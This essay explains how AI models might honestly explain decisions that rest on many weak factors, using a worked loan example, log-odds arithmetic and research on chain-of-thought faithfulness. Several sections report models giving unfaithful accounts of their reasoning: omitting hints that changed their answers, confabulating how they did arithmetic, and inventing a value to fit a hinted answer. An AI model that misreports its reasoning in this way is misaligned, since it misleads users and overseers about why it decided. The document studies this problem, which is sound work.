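# How an AI should explain decisions that rest on many weak factors

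## Decisions that rest on many weak factors

People ask AI models for many judgments that rest on dozens of facts, such as whether to lend to an applicant or which of two candidates to interview. Each fact shifts the answer a little, and the outcome depends on how they add up. When asked for its reasons, the model often names only a few of these facts in a sentence or two, which can mislead even when everything it says is true. Work on explaining such decisions honestly draws on statistics, the philosophy of reasons, and experiments with large language models, the text-producing networks behind systems such as Claude and Gemini.

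In an invented example, a bank asks a model whether to decline a loan application. Before the model reads the file, declining and approving are equally likely to be right. The file contains 40 relevant facts, such as the applicant's income and length of employment. A fact or feature that moves the decision one way or the other is a *factor*, and its *weight* is how far it moves the decision when everything else stays fixed. All 40 factors here have the same weight; 30 of them favour declining and the other 10 favour approving. The model assigns a 95.3% probability to declining being right, so it recommends declining. Removing any one of the 30 factors for declining lowers the probability to 94.5% but doesn't change the recommendation.

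### Adding up evidence in log-odds

Each factor in the loan file pushes by 0.15, and the unit is log-odds. If p is the probability that declining is right, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

An even chance means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. Positive values favour declining and negative values favour approving. The whole decision is then one line of arithmetic:

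0 + (30 × 0.15) − (10 × 0.15) = 4.5 − 1.5 = 3.0

Log-odds of 3.0 correspond to odds of about 20 to 1, or a probability of 95.3%. Removing one of the supporting factors lowers the log-odds to 2.85, which gives odds of about 17 to 1, or 94.5%.

Percentages would be more familiar, but the percentage-point changes from separate factors can't be summed to get their combined effect. A single supporting factor raises the probability from 50% to 53.7% when it is considered alone from an even start, but only from 94.5% to 95.3% when it is added last, although it multiplies the odds by about 1.16 in both cases. The discrepancy is larger with many factors. Removing one of the thirty supporting factors lowers the model's probability by about 0.7 percentage points. Thirty such losses add up to about 22 points, but removing all thirty factors together would lower the probability from 95.3% to 18.2%, a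 drop of about 77 points.

Statisticians call a push of this kind the weight of evidence. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace the idea to the philosopher Charles Peirce in 1878 and build a method of explaining model predictions on it. The log-odds after seeing the evidence equal the log-odds before plus the weight of the evidence. In their example, a doctor knows that a fever roughly doubles the odds that a patient has the flu, so the fever has a weight of ln 2, about 0.69, or between four and five of the loan factors. Equivalently, a fever is about twice as common among people with the flu as among people without it. The doctor also needs to know how common flu is, because the result depends heavily on the starting odds. If only one application in ten deserved refusal, the same loan file would start from −2.2 and end at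 0.8, a probability of 69%.

Adding up the pushes like this assumes that the factors are independent. *The Mathematics of Questions* (2025) shows that two facts are independent evidence for a claim if they are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. So income and time in the job would have to be unrelated among applicants the bank should approve, and also among those it should decline. Real files routinely break this condition, and when factors overlap, a plain sum overstates the confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) reports that some philosophers have related doubts about reasons in general, holding that reasons do not combine by simple addition or that their strength varies with context. The loan example ignores these complications to keep the sum easy to follow.

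### The same confidence from one factor

A second applicant went bankrupt last year, which adds 3.5 towards declining. A few small factors in the applicant's favour subtract 0.5. The total is again 3.0, so the model gives the same advice with the same 95.3% probability. Without the bankruptcy, the total would be −0.5, the probability that declining is right would be 37.8%, and the model would advise approval.

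The second applicant's refusal is a *concentrated decision*, one that depends on one or a few factors and would change if they were removed. The first applicant's is a *spread decision*, because it rests on so many factors that removing any single one would not change it. Returning the model to an even chance would take the removal of twenty of the thirty supporting factors. Nobody could tell from the answer or the stated confidence which refusal was which.

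The boundary is not sharp. Four factors of 0.75 each also add up to 3.0, and none of them is decisive alone. But four factors, unlike thirty, fit into a sentence, so it makes sense to count the four-factor case as concentrated.

### Factors in the case and contributions in the network

Income and length of employment are facts about the applicant. The model that weighs them is a network of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers, and its output also comes from adding up small contributions. These two levels are easy to confuse, but a decision that rests on a few facts can still depend on many neurons, and the reverse is also possible.

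Arithmetic is the clearest case. The answer to 226 − 68 depends only on two numbers and a minus sign, but a language model can reach it by combining small contributions from many neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traces how four language models do such calculations. In one of them, Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, were enough to produce correct answers. Each of these neurons does something crude. One becomes active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. The right answer, 158, gets a small boost from that neuron and from many others, which together give it the highest score.

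Anthropic found something similar when it examined how its Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds 36 and 59. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two paths running in parallel, one estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. This is a *confabulation*, a sincere-sounding account of one's reasons that does not match what produced the answer. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums without such hints.

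Conversely, when a case involves many considerations, what happens inside the model can apparently be fairly simple. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 value statements to support or oppose, on topics such as abortion. They looked for the main direction along which the network's internal activity varied. In one middle layer, that direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's final choice, and no other direction correlated nearly as strongly. They compare this to a juror who compresses days of conflicting testimony into one verdict.

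A verdict that can be read from a single internal axis may still rest on many facts. The loan decision also ends in one number, 3.0, but forty factors went into it. The experiment also used short statements, which are very different from a loan file.

Someone who wants to understand a refusal usually needs an explanation in terms of their own case, such as a wrong income figure they can correct, rather than neurons they can do nothing about. Looking inside the network is useful mainly for checking what the model reports, and for now that check is only partial. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the full study behind the addition example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

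### Faithful, complete and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what influenced the decision, and *plausible* if it sounds right to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), the usual reference for this distinction, describes what may be the worst combination, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In its example, a judge sees such an explanation alongside a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

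We need a third term to describe explanations of spread decisions. An explanation is *complete* if it includes every factor that had a real influence on the decision. Suppose the model tells the first loan applicant that a short employment history counted against the application, and this was one of the thirty factors. The statement is faithful but far from complete. If the model had cited existing debts when debt played no part, the statement would have been unfaithful and probably just as plausible.

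It is easy to make an explanation complete if nothing else matters. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could pass one common test of faithfulness perfectly by repeating its whole input as its explanation. That explanation would include every influential word, but the reader couldn't tell those words from the irrelevant ones.

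In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note that a model can faithfully report how it reached a wrong answer. Such a report lets someone find the mistake. The researchers worry more that people will find a model's explanation persuasive when its prediction is wrong, which happened often in experiments they cite.

Plausibility is easy to measure by asking readers. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. Researchers rely on proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. The loan example stipulates the true weight of each factor, but with a real model someone has to estimate these weights, for instance by changing the file and observing how the answer changes.

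### Explanation and justification

Someone who asks "Why did you decline this?" may want an account of what produced the decision or a case for it. Miller's (2017) survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word *justification* only for the second, which explains why a decision is good without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. Similarly, a definition quoted in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) distinguishes how the system arrived at the prediction from why we should believe the prediction is correct.

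Philosophers draw much the same distinction between the reasons that favour an action and the reasons for which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but a corrupt minister's actual motive may be to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. In that case, a speech about child obesity would justify the tax but give a false explanation of why she introduced it.

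A bank officer could defend the first loan refusal in the same way, picking the three most respectable of the thirty factors and arguing from them. That is fine as long as everyone knows it is an argument. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose treating a model's *self-explanation*, its own verbal account of why it decided as it did, as an argument for people to evaluate. The problem comes when the applicant mistakes the argument for an account of how the decision was made. This is an easy mistake when a decision rests on many weak factors, because the officer can always find a good short argument, even though an accurate account would be long.

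### Reasons written before and after the answer

A model can answer first and explain later, or it can write out a *reasoning trace* (also called a chain of thought) while working towards its answer. Siegel and colleagues distinguish whether the answer causally depends on such text from whether the text describes the decision accurately. The answer can depend only on text that comes before it, but an account given afterwards could still be accurate, much as a person can remember correctly why they did something.

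Reasoning written before an answer does not necessarily influence it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models on four kinds of question with two possible answers. They tried to predict each final answer from the model's internal activity immediately before any reasoning appeared, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predictions scored above 0.99 for every model on questions about whether a social interaction is acceptable. They scored between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction, the task where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most.

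The researchers then replaced the models' written reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 model-task pairs, this changed the answer at most a fifth of the time. So the models mostly did not need the written reasoning, although deliberately misleading reasoning could still change their answers. When the researchers pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer, the written reasoning often changed to support that answer, in one case with the invented premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

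Readers can at least check false premises, but a result from Lu and colleagues is more troubling for decisions that rest on many weak factors. They pushed a model along its judgment axis on a question about toads and frogs. When pushed towards "no", the model wrote about how the two animals differ, and when pushed towards "yes", it wrote about their taxonomic relationship. The verdict determined which evidence the model gave. A loan file with thirty points on one side and ten on the other also contains evidence for either answer.

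We can only guess how far this carries over to loan decisions. Weighing forty small facts seems closer to judging a social situation than to a deduction in which each step depends on the last, which would suggest that much of the weighing happens before the first word of reasoning. But Cox and colleagues tested models of at most nine billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, and did not test them on loan files like these.

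### Why anyone asks for reasons

According to Miller's survey, people seek explanations mainly to learn how something works so that they can predict and influence it. They also seek them to assign blame or to reconcile an event with what they already believed. Four purposes recur in explanations of automated decisions, and each is harder to achieve when the decision rests on many weak factors.

An applicant may want to contest the refusal. If the bankruptcy in the second file belongs to someone else with the same name, proving that is enough to overturn the decision. In the first file, suppose the employment record is wrong and the corrected entry counts in the applicant's favour. The total falls only from 3.0 to 2.7, and the probability from 95.3% to 93.7%. It would take ten such corrections to bring the probability down to 50%. The same applies to an applicant who wants to know what to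 change before reapplying.

A loan officer wants an explanation to help decide whether to trust the model's advice, and needs to know whether the model used the kinds of factors a careful lender would consider. A developer or auditor is looking for faults. One of the thirty factors may be the applicant's postcode. It made no difference to this refusal, so a list of the main reasons could reasonably omit it, but across thousands of applications the same push of 0.15 will change the outcome of some that were close to the threshold.

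The explainer may have purposes too. Miller observes that if an AI system's explanation is meant to build trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could work better than the true cause. *Explaining Explanations in AI* describes the risk that an explainer will choose what to explain in order to discourage people from contesting a decision. A bank with thirty true reasons to choose from could do this without saying anything false. It could cite the short employment history, and the applicant might wait two years to fix it, then reapply and find that the model's confidence is still 93.7%.

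## What a short reason tells the listener

Suppose the model tells a loan officer, "I advise declining because of A, B and C," naming three of the thirty factors that count against the first applicant. The officer could take this to mean any of the four things in the table. Only one of them is true for the first applicant, while all four are true for the second, whose refusal rests on a bankruptcy.

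| What the officer may conclude | First applicant: "because of A, B and C" | Second applicant: "because of the bankruptcy" |
|---|---|---|
| The named factors had influence | True: 0.15 each | True: 3.5 |
| They had more influence than anything unmentioned | False: the other 37 factors weigh the same | True: everything else comes to 0.5 |
| Together they carry most of the decision | False: 7.5% of the total weight | True: 87.5% of the total weight |
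| Without them the advice would differ | False: the model still advises declining, at 92.8% | True: the model advises approval |

The 7.5% is 0.45 out of a total weight of 6.0 for the factors on both sides. The share is still only 10% if we count just the thirty factors for declining. The second claim comes closest to being true, since nothing the model left out weighed more than A, B or C, but that is only because every factor weighs the same. The fourth claim is badly wrong. Even if all three entries were errors and the corrected entries counted in the applicant's favour, the model's probability that declining is right would still be 89.1%.

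### How a list implies more than it states

The word "because" commits the model only to the first claim. In *Logic and Conversation*, a 1967 lecture published in 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners infer the rest. They assume that the speaker is cooperating, which includes giving as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Grice's best-known example is a reference letter for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and regular attendance at tutorials. Nothing in the letter is false, but the writer taught the candidate and knows what the reader wants to hear about, so the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy.

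The loan officer can reason the same way about where the list stops. A cooperative adviser would have mentioned a fourth factor if it had mattered as much as C, which gives the second claim. The third and fourth follow if the officer also assumes that the reasons given for a refusal must be enough to produce one. An officer who knows that the file holds forty facts will expect a selection, but probably of the most important ones, and in this file no factor is more important than another.

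Grice also offered a way to distinguish what a speaker implies from what the speaker states. A speaker can withdraw an implication without contradiction. For example, "Because of A, B and C, though 27 other things counted just as much" is odd but consistent. A model that leaves out the second half has therefore stated nothing false, and checking its statements one by one won't reveal the misleading implication that A, B and C counted more than the rest.

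The inference depends on the officer believing that the model knows its own reasons. If a friend says that someone lives "somewhere in the south of France", we conclude that the friend doesn't know the town. Likewise, a model might stop at three factors because it can't identify the others that influenced it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly described how it had added two numbers. But the officer has no particular cause to suspect this, because people usually believe what speakers say about their own reasons.

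A partial explanation can still be a good one. The philosopher David Lewis held, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash whose causes included an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver. Someone who blames the tyre and someone who blames the drink needn't disagree about what happened, because they may pick out different parts of the same history according to what they care about. The whole history of any event is too long to tell, so on this view every explanation is partial, and naming three factors out of forty does explain the refusal.

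Lewis also counted information about the general shape of a causal history as explanation. "Many small things counted against this application and none of them decided it" therefore explains the decision, even without naming any factor. It also prevents the false conclusions that a listener might draw from the list of A, B and C.

Together, Grice and Lewis suggest a standard that a short explanation can meet. It may leave out almost everything, but the factors it names must have influenced the decision. It also must not leave the listener believing that those factors outweighed the rest, accounted for most of the decision or settled it, unless they did.

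### The hint experiment

Researchers disagree about when an omission makes a model's explanation unfaithful. Much of the argument concerns one kind of experiment, best known from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. They compared a model's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. When the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning trace mentioned the hint. If it didn't, the trace had left out something that demonstrably changed the answer.

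They used six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reports a later experiment, adapted all six, and its versions were:

- the opinion of a Stanford professor
- a reference to an answer the model supposedly gave earlier
- an arrangement of the options that always puts the suggested answer first
- an answer key in the question's metadata
- the answer that an automated grader expects
- an answer that someone obtained by unauthorised access to the key

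In the later experiment, all six hints for a question point to the same wrong answer, which makes the kinds of hint easier to compare.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time overall and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025. The rates seem to depend a good deal on the set-up, because another experiment the paper cites, by Chua and Evans, found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable training in reasoning, did so 7% of the time. *Lie to Me* notes that its more explicit wording may raise both the share of hints that work and the share that models acknowledge.

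An earlier experiment by Turpin and colleagues shows that a model's explanation can completely omit a factor that influenced its answer. They ordered the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their explanations never mentioned the position of the options and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

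All these tests count only cases in which one added fact changed the answer, and no single fact does that in the first loan file. A model could acknowledge every hint that changed its answer and still present three of thirty equal reasons as if they were the only ones.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network computes along many paths at once, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. The hint may be one of them, and the trace can still report other influences correctly. They found that many traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, more than half for some models. They also object that hint tests fix in advance which factor an explanation should put first.

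A variation on the loan file supports that last objection. Suppose twenty factors favour declining and twenty favour approving, and someone adds a hint towards declining with the same weight as each of the others. The log-odds go from 0 to 0.15, so the hint has tipped the decision. But removing any one of the other twenty factors for declining would also return the log-odds to 0. A trace that named three of those factors and skipped the hint would fail the test, although the hint had no more effect than each of the three.

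To find out whether omitted hints are a matter of compression, Zaman and Srivastava let models explain themselves many times over. They drew 128 traces for each question and kept those that ended in the hinted answer. If there are n of these and c of them mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k traces includes at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. They then averaged this over the questions. Their reasoning was that if a single trace leaves the hint out for lack of room, further attempts should bring it up, whereas if the model is really unfaithful, further attempts shouldn't help.

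The effect of extra attempts depended on the kind of hint. On a single attempt, three small models left out every kind of hint at least 80% of the time. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the probability of mentioning it at least once in sixteen attempts was close to 0.9 for gemma-3-4b-it but below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. When the answer was in the metadata or marked by black squares, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three. Of two larger models, Qwen-3-32B improved on every kind of hint, most of all the professor's opinion, while Llama-3.3-70B improved mainly on the professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that models treat a human recommendation, but not the other signals, as worth acknowledging.

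These numbers support the compression story less than they seem to. The measure can never fall as k grows, and it can climb steeply even if mentions are rare accidents. If 10 of 100 traces mention the hint, faithful@1 is 10% and faithful@16 is 84%. The researchers reply that accidents would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but by the same arithmetic, a hint that models almost never mention gives a nearly flat line. The growth also matters little to the loan officer, who gets only one explanation. The counts themselves are unreliable because a language model judged which traces mentioned the hint. Compared with the researchers' own labels, it found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real.

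In another, more convincing experiment, they took traces that models had written after seeing the professor's hint but that didn't mention it, and placed them after the original question, without the hint. The traces alone changed the probability of the professor's answer, for all three small models and on all three sets of questions. So these traces helped produce the models' answers and weren't just stories added afterwards. But someone who reads such a trace sees only a persuasive case, and doesn't learn that the professor's opinion shaped the answer.

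Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that a model may reach its answer along several paths, only one of which uses the hint, while the trace describes a different path, and that their measure can't isolate this possibility. This comes closest to the first loan refusal, where A, B and C all contributed to the decision, as did 27 other factors.

### The case for a stricter standard

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable degree of it is still dangerous. To document how much other researchers rely on reasoning traces, they had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the trace being a true account of the model's reasoning. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 14 out of 35.

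They set four conditions for a faithful trace. Its steps must be relevant to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the trace must disclose all the critical causes, and the reasoning should be sound by the standards of the field. They don't ask for a report of every internal computation. In their view, a trace that omits a memorised shortcut is incomplete but not false, while one that rationalises an answer taken from a hint is actively misleading.

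Their example of the worse kind is a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to make its derivation produce that answer. Zaman and Srivastava's point about compression doesn't cover this case, because the trace contains something false as well as leaving something out.

Two of the four conditions give odd results for the first loan file. To test whether a step is relevant, Barez and colleagues suggest replacing it with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the step is irrelevant and doesn't belong in the explanation. Replacing a short employment history with a long one lowers the log-odds from 3.0 to 2.7, and the model still advises declining. Negating any of the other 29 reasons doesn't change the advice either, so the test would exclude every true reason for the refusal.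 The completeness condition has a similar problem, because it requires the critical causes and no factor here is critical.

Elsewhere the paper gives a better-fitting version of the standard, which is that an explanation should identify the important factors and correctly describe how they relate to one another in guiding the decision. In this file the factors add together, and a faithful explanation could include that.

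The same answer works against their argument that a single narrative can follow at most one of the many paths along which a network computes. They may well be right about the network, but "thirty small things against the application and ten for it" is a single narrative that covers all forty factors in the case.

Barez and colleagues defend the stricter standard against the objection that people also rationalise, and nobody expects them to report the true causes of their thoughts. They reply that in critical matters others can check a person's account against documents. They add that training can teach a model to hide its objectives, which people don't normally train to do, and that researchers are allowed to inspect a model's internal activity in ways that law and morality forbid with a human mind. They concede that detailed methods for doing so still scale poorly, so for now the last reason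 rests mostly on the hope that these methods will improve.

### Good reasons without the true causes

One way to resolve the dispute is to stop requiring an explanation to say what caused the decision. Barez and colleagues describe this view, without endorsing it, using a medical example. A model reaches the correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook knowledge. The explanation is wrong about how the model reached the diagnosis, but it helps a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis.

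The view is appealing for the first loan file, where an accurate account of the model's decision is long and the model may be unable to give it. There can be good grounds for refusing the loan regardless of which factors produced the model's decision, and an officer can check those grounds against the file.

They object that such explanations can lead people to trust the model too much and can hide systematic errors that people can find only by examining the real computation. The model's use of the applicant's postcode, one of the thirty factors, could be such an error. A lender is unlikely to offer the postcode as a justification, so someone who reads only justifications won't find out that the model uses it.

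A, B and C are also a poor justification for the refusal, a problem specific to spread decisions. They add 0.45 towards declining, while the ten factors in the applicant's favour subtract 1.5. An officer who weighed only these thirteen factors would get −1.05, a 25.9% probability that declining is right, and would approve the loan. Only the balance of all forty factors justifies the refusal, so a sound justification has to mention that balance too.

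### Judging explanations by their use

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge self-explanations by their *actionability* as well, meaning how much they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They consider existing tests of faithfulness unsuited to language models, and they suggest uses that depend less on the model's account of its own reasoning. A model could put the results of a more technical explanation method into plain words, though they warn that it may leave out or invent causal claims, so the wording needs a separate check. A model could also set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. In the loan case, the model would give the officer considerations on both sides without a recommendation, so there would be no model decision to explain.

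One objection is that a false explanation can be useful, or at least feel useful. Herrewijnen and colleagues largely grant this, but they call actionability a complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Their proposal therefore still needs a way to establish faithfulness, which they find very hard to measure.

Faithfulness isn't enough either when a decision rests on many weak factors. The applicant who waits two years to fix a short employment history is acting on a faithful statement, and would probably have called it helpful when they heard it. "Many small things counted against you" suggests no particular action, but it could have saved the applicant those two years. A fair test of an explanation's usefulness would have to measure what happened after people acted on it.

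### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It rules out lying and intentionally creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. It says Claude should share relevant information by default and be transparent about its confidence and reasoning. The reasoning Claude writes before an answer should also reflect what drives its behaviour.

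Under these rules, a model that named A, B and C to make the officer think they had settled the matter would be acting dishonestly, even though each reason is true. A model that named three reasons because people usually name about three would create the same false impression unintentionally, so the ban on deception doesn't clearly apply. However, the request to share relevant information favours telling the officer that there were many more factors. The constitution has no specific rule for reporting thirty reasons of equal weight.

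OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another is human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

An explanation that is truthful about what the model does can't cite debts that played no part in the refusal. But this brief statement of the value doesn't settle whether A, B and C are an acceptable answer, because that depends on whether truthfulness also covers what a listener will infer. The value of human agency suggests that it should, because an applicant who misunderstands the refusal will find it harder to choose what to do about it.

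The reorganisation also removed much of the Spec's detailed style guidance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the aim is for models to exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) still sees the Spec as a document of principles and rules, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Explaining in one sentence why the first applicant was refused is a difficult case, because every reason the model could name is true but almost any short list of them will mislead.

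## Finding out how widely a decision is spread

A model can honestly tell the first applicant that many small things counted against the application only if someone knows this is true. Finding this out for a real model takes five steps: repeating the decision, listing the possible factors, varying them at random, removing them in increasingly large groups, and summarising how the weight is distributed.

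### Repeating the decision and listing the factors

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same file can get different advice on different runs. A tester who runs each version once may mistake this noise for the effect of an edit. Noise also makes small weights hard to detect. Suppose the model advises declining in 95.3% of runs on the complete file, and in 94.5% after the tester removes one supporting factor. A tester who only counts recommendations would need about 14,000 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recording a graded answer, such as a score or the probability the model gives to the word "decline", requires far fewer runs.

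The next step is to list every factor that might matter. People tend to list the factors they expect, so Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model propose candidates instead. For each of three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), this model read about 30 inputs but none of the tested model's answers. Their software then wrote two versions of each test input, one with more of the proposed factor and one with less, and compared the decisions. Across seven models, they found factors that earlier manual studies had not covered, such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing.

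The effects were small. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate rose by 3.7 percentage points when a sentence in the file gave the applicant a minority religion. Nobody could see that in one application, but it was clear over 2,500. When many factors are tested, some will seem to matter by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues required stronger evidence for each factor the more of them they tested.

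### Estimating the weights

The obvious experiment removes one factor at a time. A better one removes each factor with a probability of one half, independently of the others, records the log-odds, and repeats this many times. The tester then fits a regression:

log-odds = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

Here x₁ is 1 if the first factor is in the file and 0 if it is not, w₁ is its estimated weight, and b is the model's baseline with an empty file. Every run now helps estimate all forty weights. If the tester instead divided the runs evenly among the complete file and forty versions that each lack one factor, the same precision would take about twenty times as many runs.

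*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to find out which sentences of a document led a model to its response. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences, each with its own unknown weight. Fewer runs than weights can be enough because the regression assumes that only a few sentences matter and sets most of the other weights to zero. That assumption suited the paper's data but is wrong for the first loan file. A tester who suspects that a decision is spread across many factors should use an ordinary regression and do more runs than there are factors, preferably several times as many.

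### A real case: hiring scores

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, estimated how much weight Gemini 2.0 Flash gives to different attributes of freelance software developers. They generated 10,800 artificial profiles covering every combination of attributes such as skills, experience, daily rate, reputation, education and first name. They paired each profile with 16 project descriptions, making 172,800 pairs, and asked the model to rate the likelihood of a hire from 0 to 10. They ran each pair three times, and the scores differed for only 2.48% of pairs, never by more than a point.

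In real profiles, experienced people tend to charge more, which makes the effects of experience and daily rate hard to separate. Here every level of experience appears equally often with every daily rate, so the regression can separate them.

Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points compared with an ideal candidate, and having no reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.2. A poorly matching skill took off 0.7 points, an unsuitable daily rate up to 0.6, and a preference for remote work on an on-site project 0.5. Part-time work, education, industry and the size of the previous employer each changed the score by less than 0.1. Female and Arabic-sounding names made almost no difference on average.

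A weighted sum of the attributes explained 90% of the variation in scores. A random forest, which can also pick up combinations of attributes, explained 93%. So in this task, the model behaved almost as if it were adding up points for each attribute.

These weights depend on the question as well as on the model. When the researchers asked the model to rank three candidates instead of scoring them one by one, skills became by far the most important attribute, experience and reputation lost weight, and names and education gained some. The weights are also averages over all the profiles. A candidate whose only flaw is a poorly matching skill loses points for that one reason, even if the model can weigh many attributes. The tester therefore has to vary a person's own file to explain that person's result.

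### Removing factors in groups

The next step is to check the estimates on the actual file by removing factors, first singly and then in groups of growing size, starting with the heaviest. For the first loan applicant, it gives:

| Supporting factors removed | Log-odds | Probability that declining is right | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 95.3% | Decline |
| 1 | 2.85 | 94.5% | Decline |
| 5 | 2.25 | 90.5% | Decline |
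| 10 | 1.5 | 81.8% | Decline |
| 20 | 0 | 50% | Even |
| 21 | −0.15 | 46.3% | Approve |

The advice flips only after 21 supporting factors are gone. In the second applicant's file it flips as soon as the bankruptcy is gone.

A decision can survive the removal of each input in turn and still depend on one fact, if that fact appears in more than one place. Suppose the second applicant's bankruptcy appears in both the credit report and a covering letter. Removing either mention changes nothing, since the model can still read the other, but removing both reverses the advice. A tester who removed only one mention at a time would wrongly conclude that no factor was decisive.

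This happens often in long documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions whose answers appear more than once in a report, for example in a chart and again in the text. Depending on the model, 41–56% of the initially correct answers stayed correct when the researchers masked only the place that the benchmark lists as the source, but failed when they masked every copy. The groups should therefore be based on meaning, so that all mentions of a fact are removed together.

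The threshold for counting an effect also matters. *Jevidence* (2026), which compares ways of finding the evidence behind a model's answer, counts a deletion as moving the answer if it lowers the answer's probability by at least 0.05. By that threshold, none of the forty factors in the first loan file would count as having an effect. The paper also finds that removing pieces of evidence one at a time fails when the evidence is redundant.

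An unchanged answer after a passage is removed also doesn't show that the model hadn't used the passage, because the model may know the same fact from training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing a passage can reveal where a model's claim came from. Single removals scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model tested. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents a method for estimating the effects of removals with mathematical guarantees, and its estimates were accurate on a small Llama model. But even perfect estimates of the effect of removing each passage alone can't distinguish a decision that rests on thirty weak facts from one that rests on a single strong fact stated twice.

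### The coverage curve and the effective number

Once the tester has the weights, they can sort the factors from heaviest to lightest, ignoring direction, and calculate the share of the total weight that the top k factors cover. Plotting these shares against k gives a coverage curve. The table lists points on the curves for both loan files and the hiring study. The figures for the bankrupt applicant assume five factors of 0.1 each in the applicant's favor, and those for the hiring study use the largest effect of each attribute.

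| | First loan file | Bankruptcy file | Hiring scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 factor | 2.5% | 87.5% | 41% |
| Top 2 | 5% | 90% | 63% |
| Top 3 | 7.5% | 92.5% | 76% |
| Top 5 | 12.5% | 97.5% | 96% |
| Effective number of factors | 40 | 1.3 | 4 |

The last row condenses the whole curve into one figure:

effective number = (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)² / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

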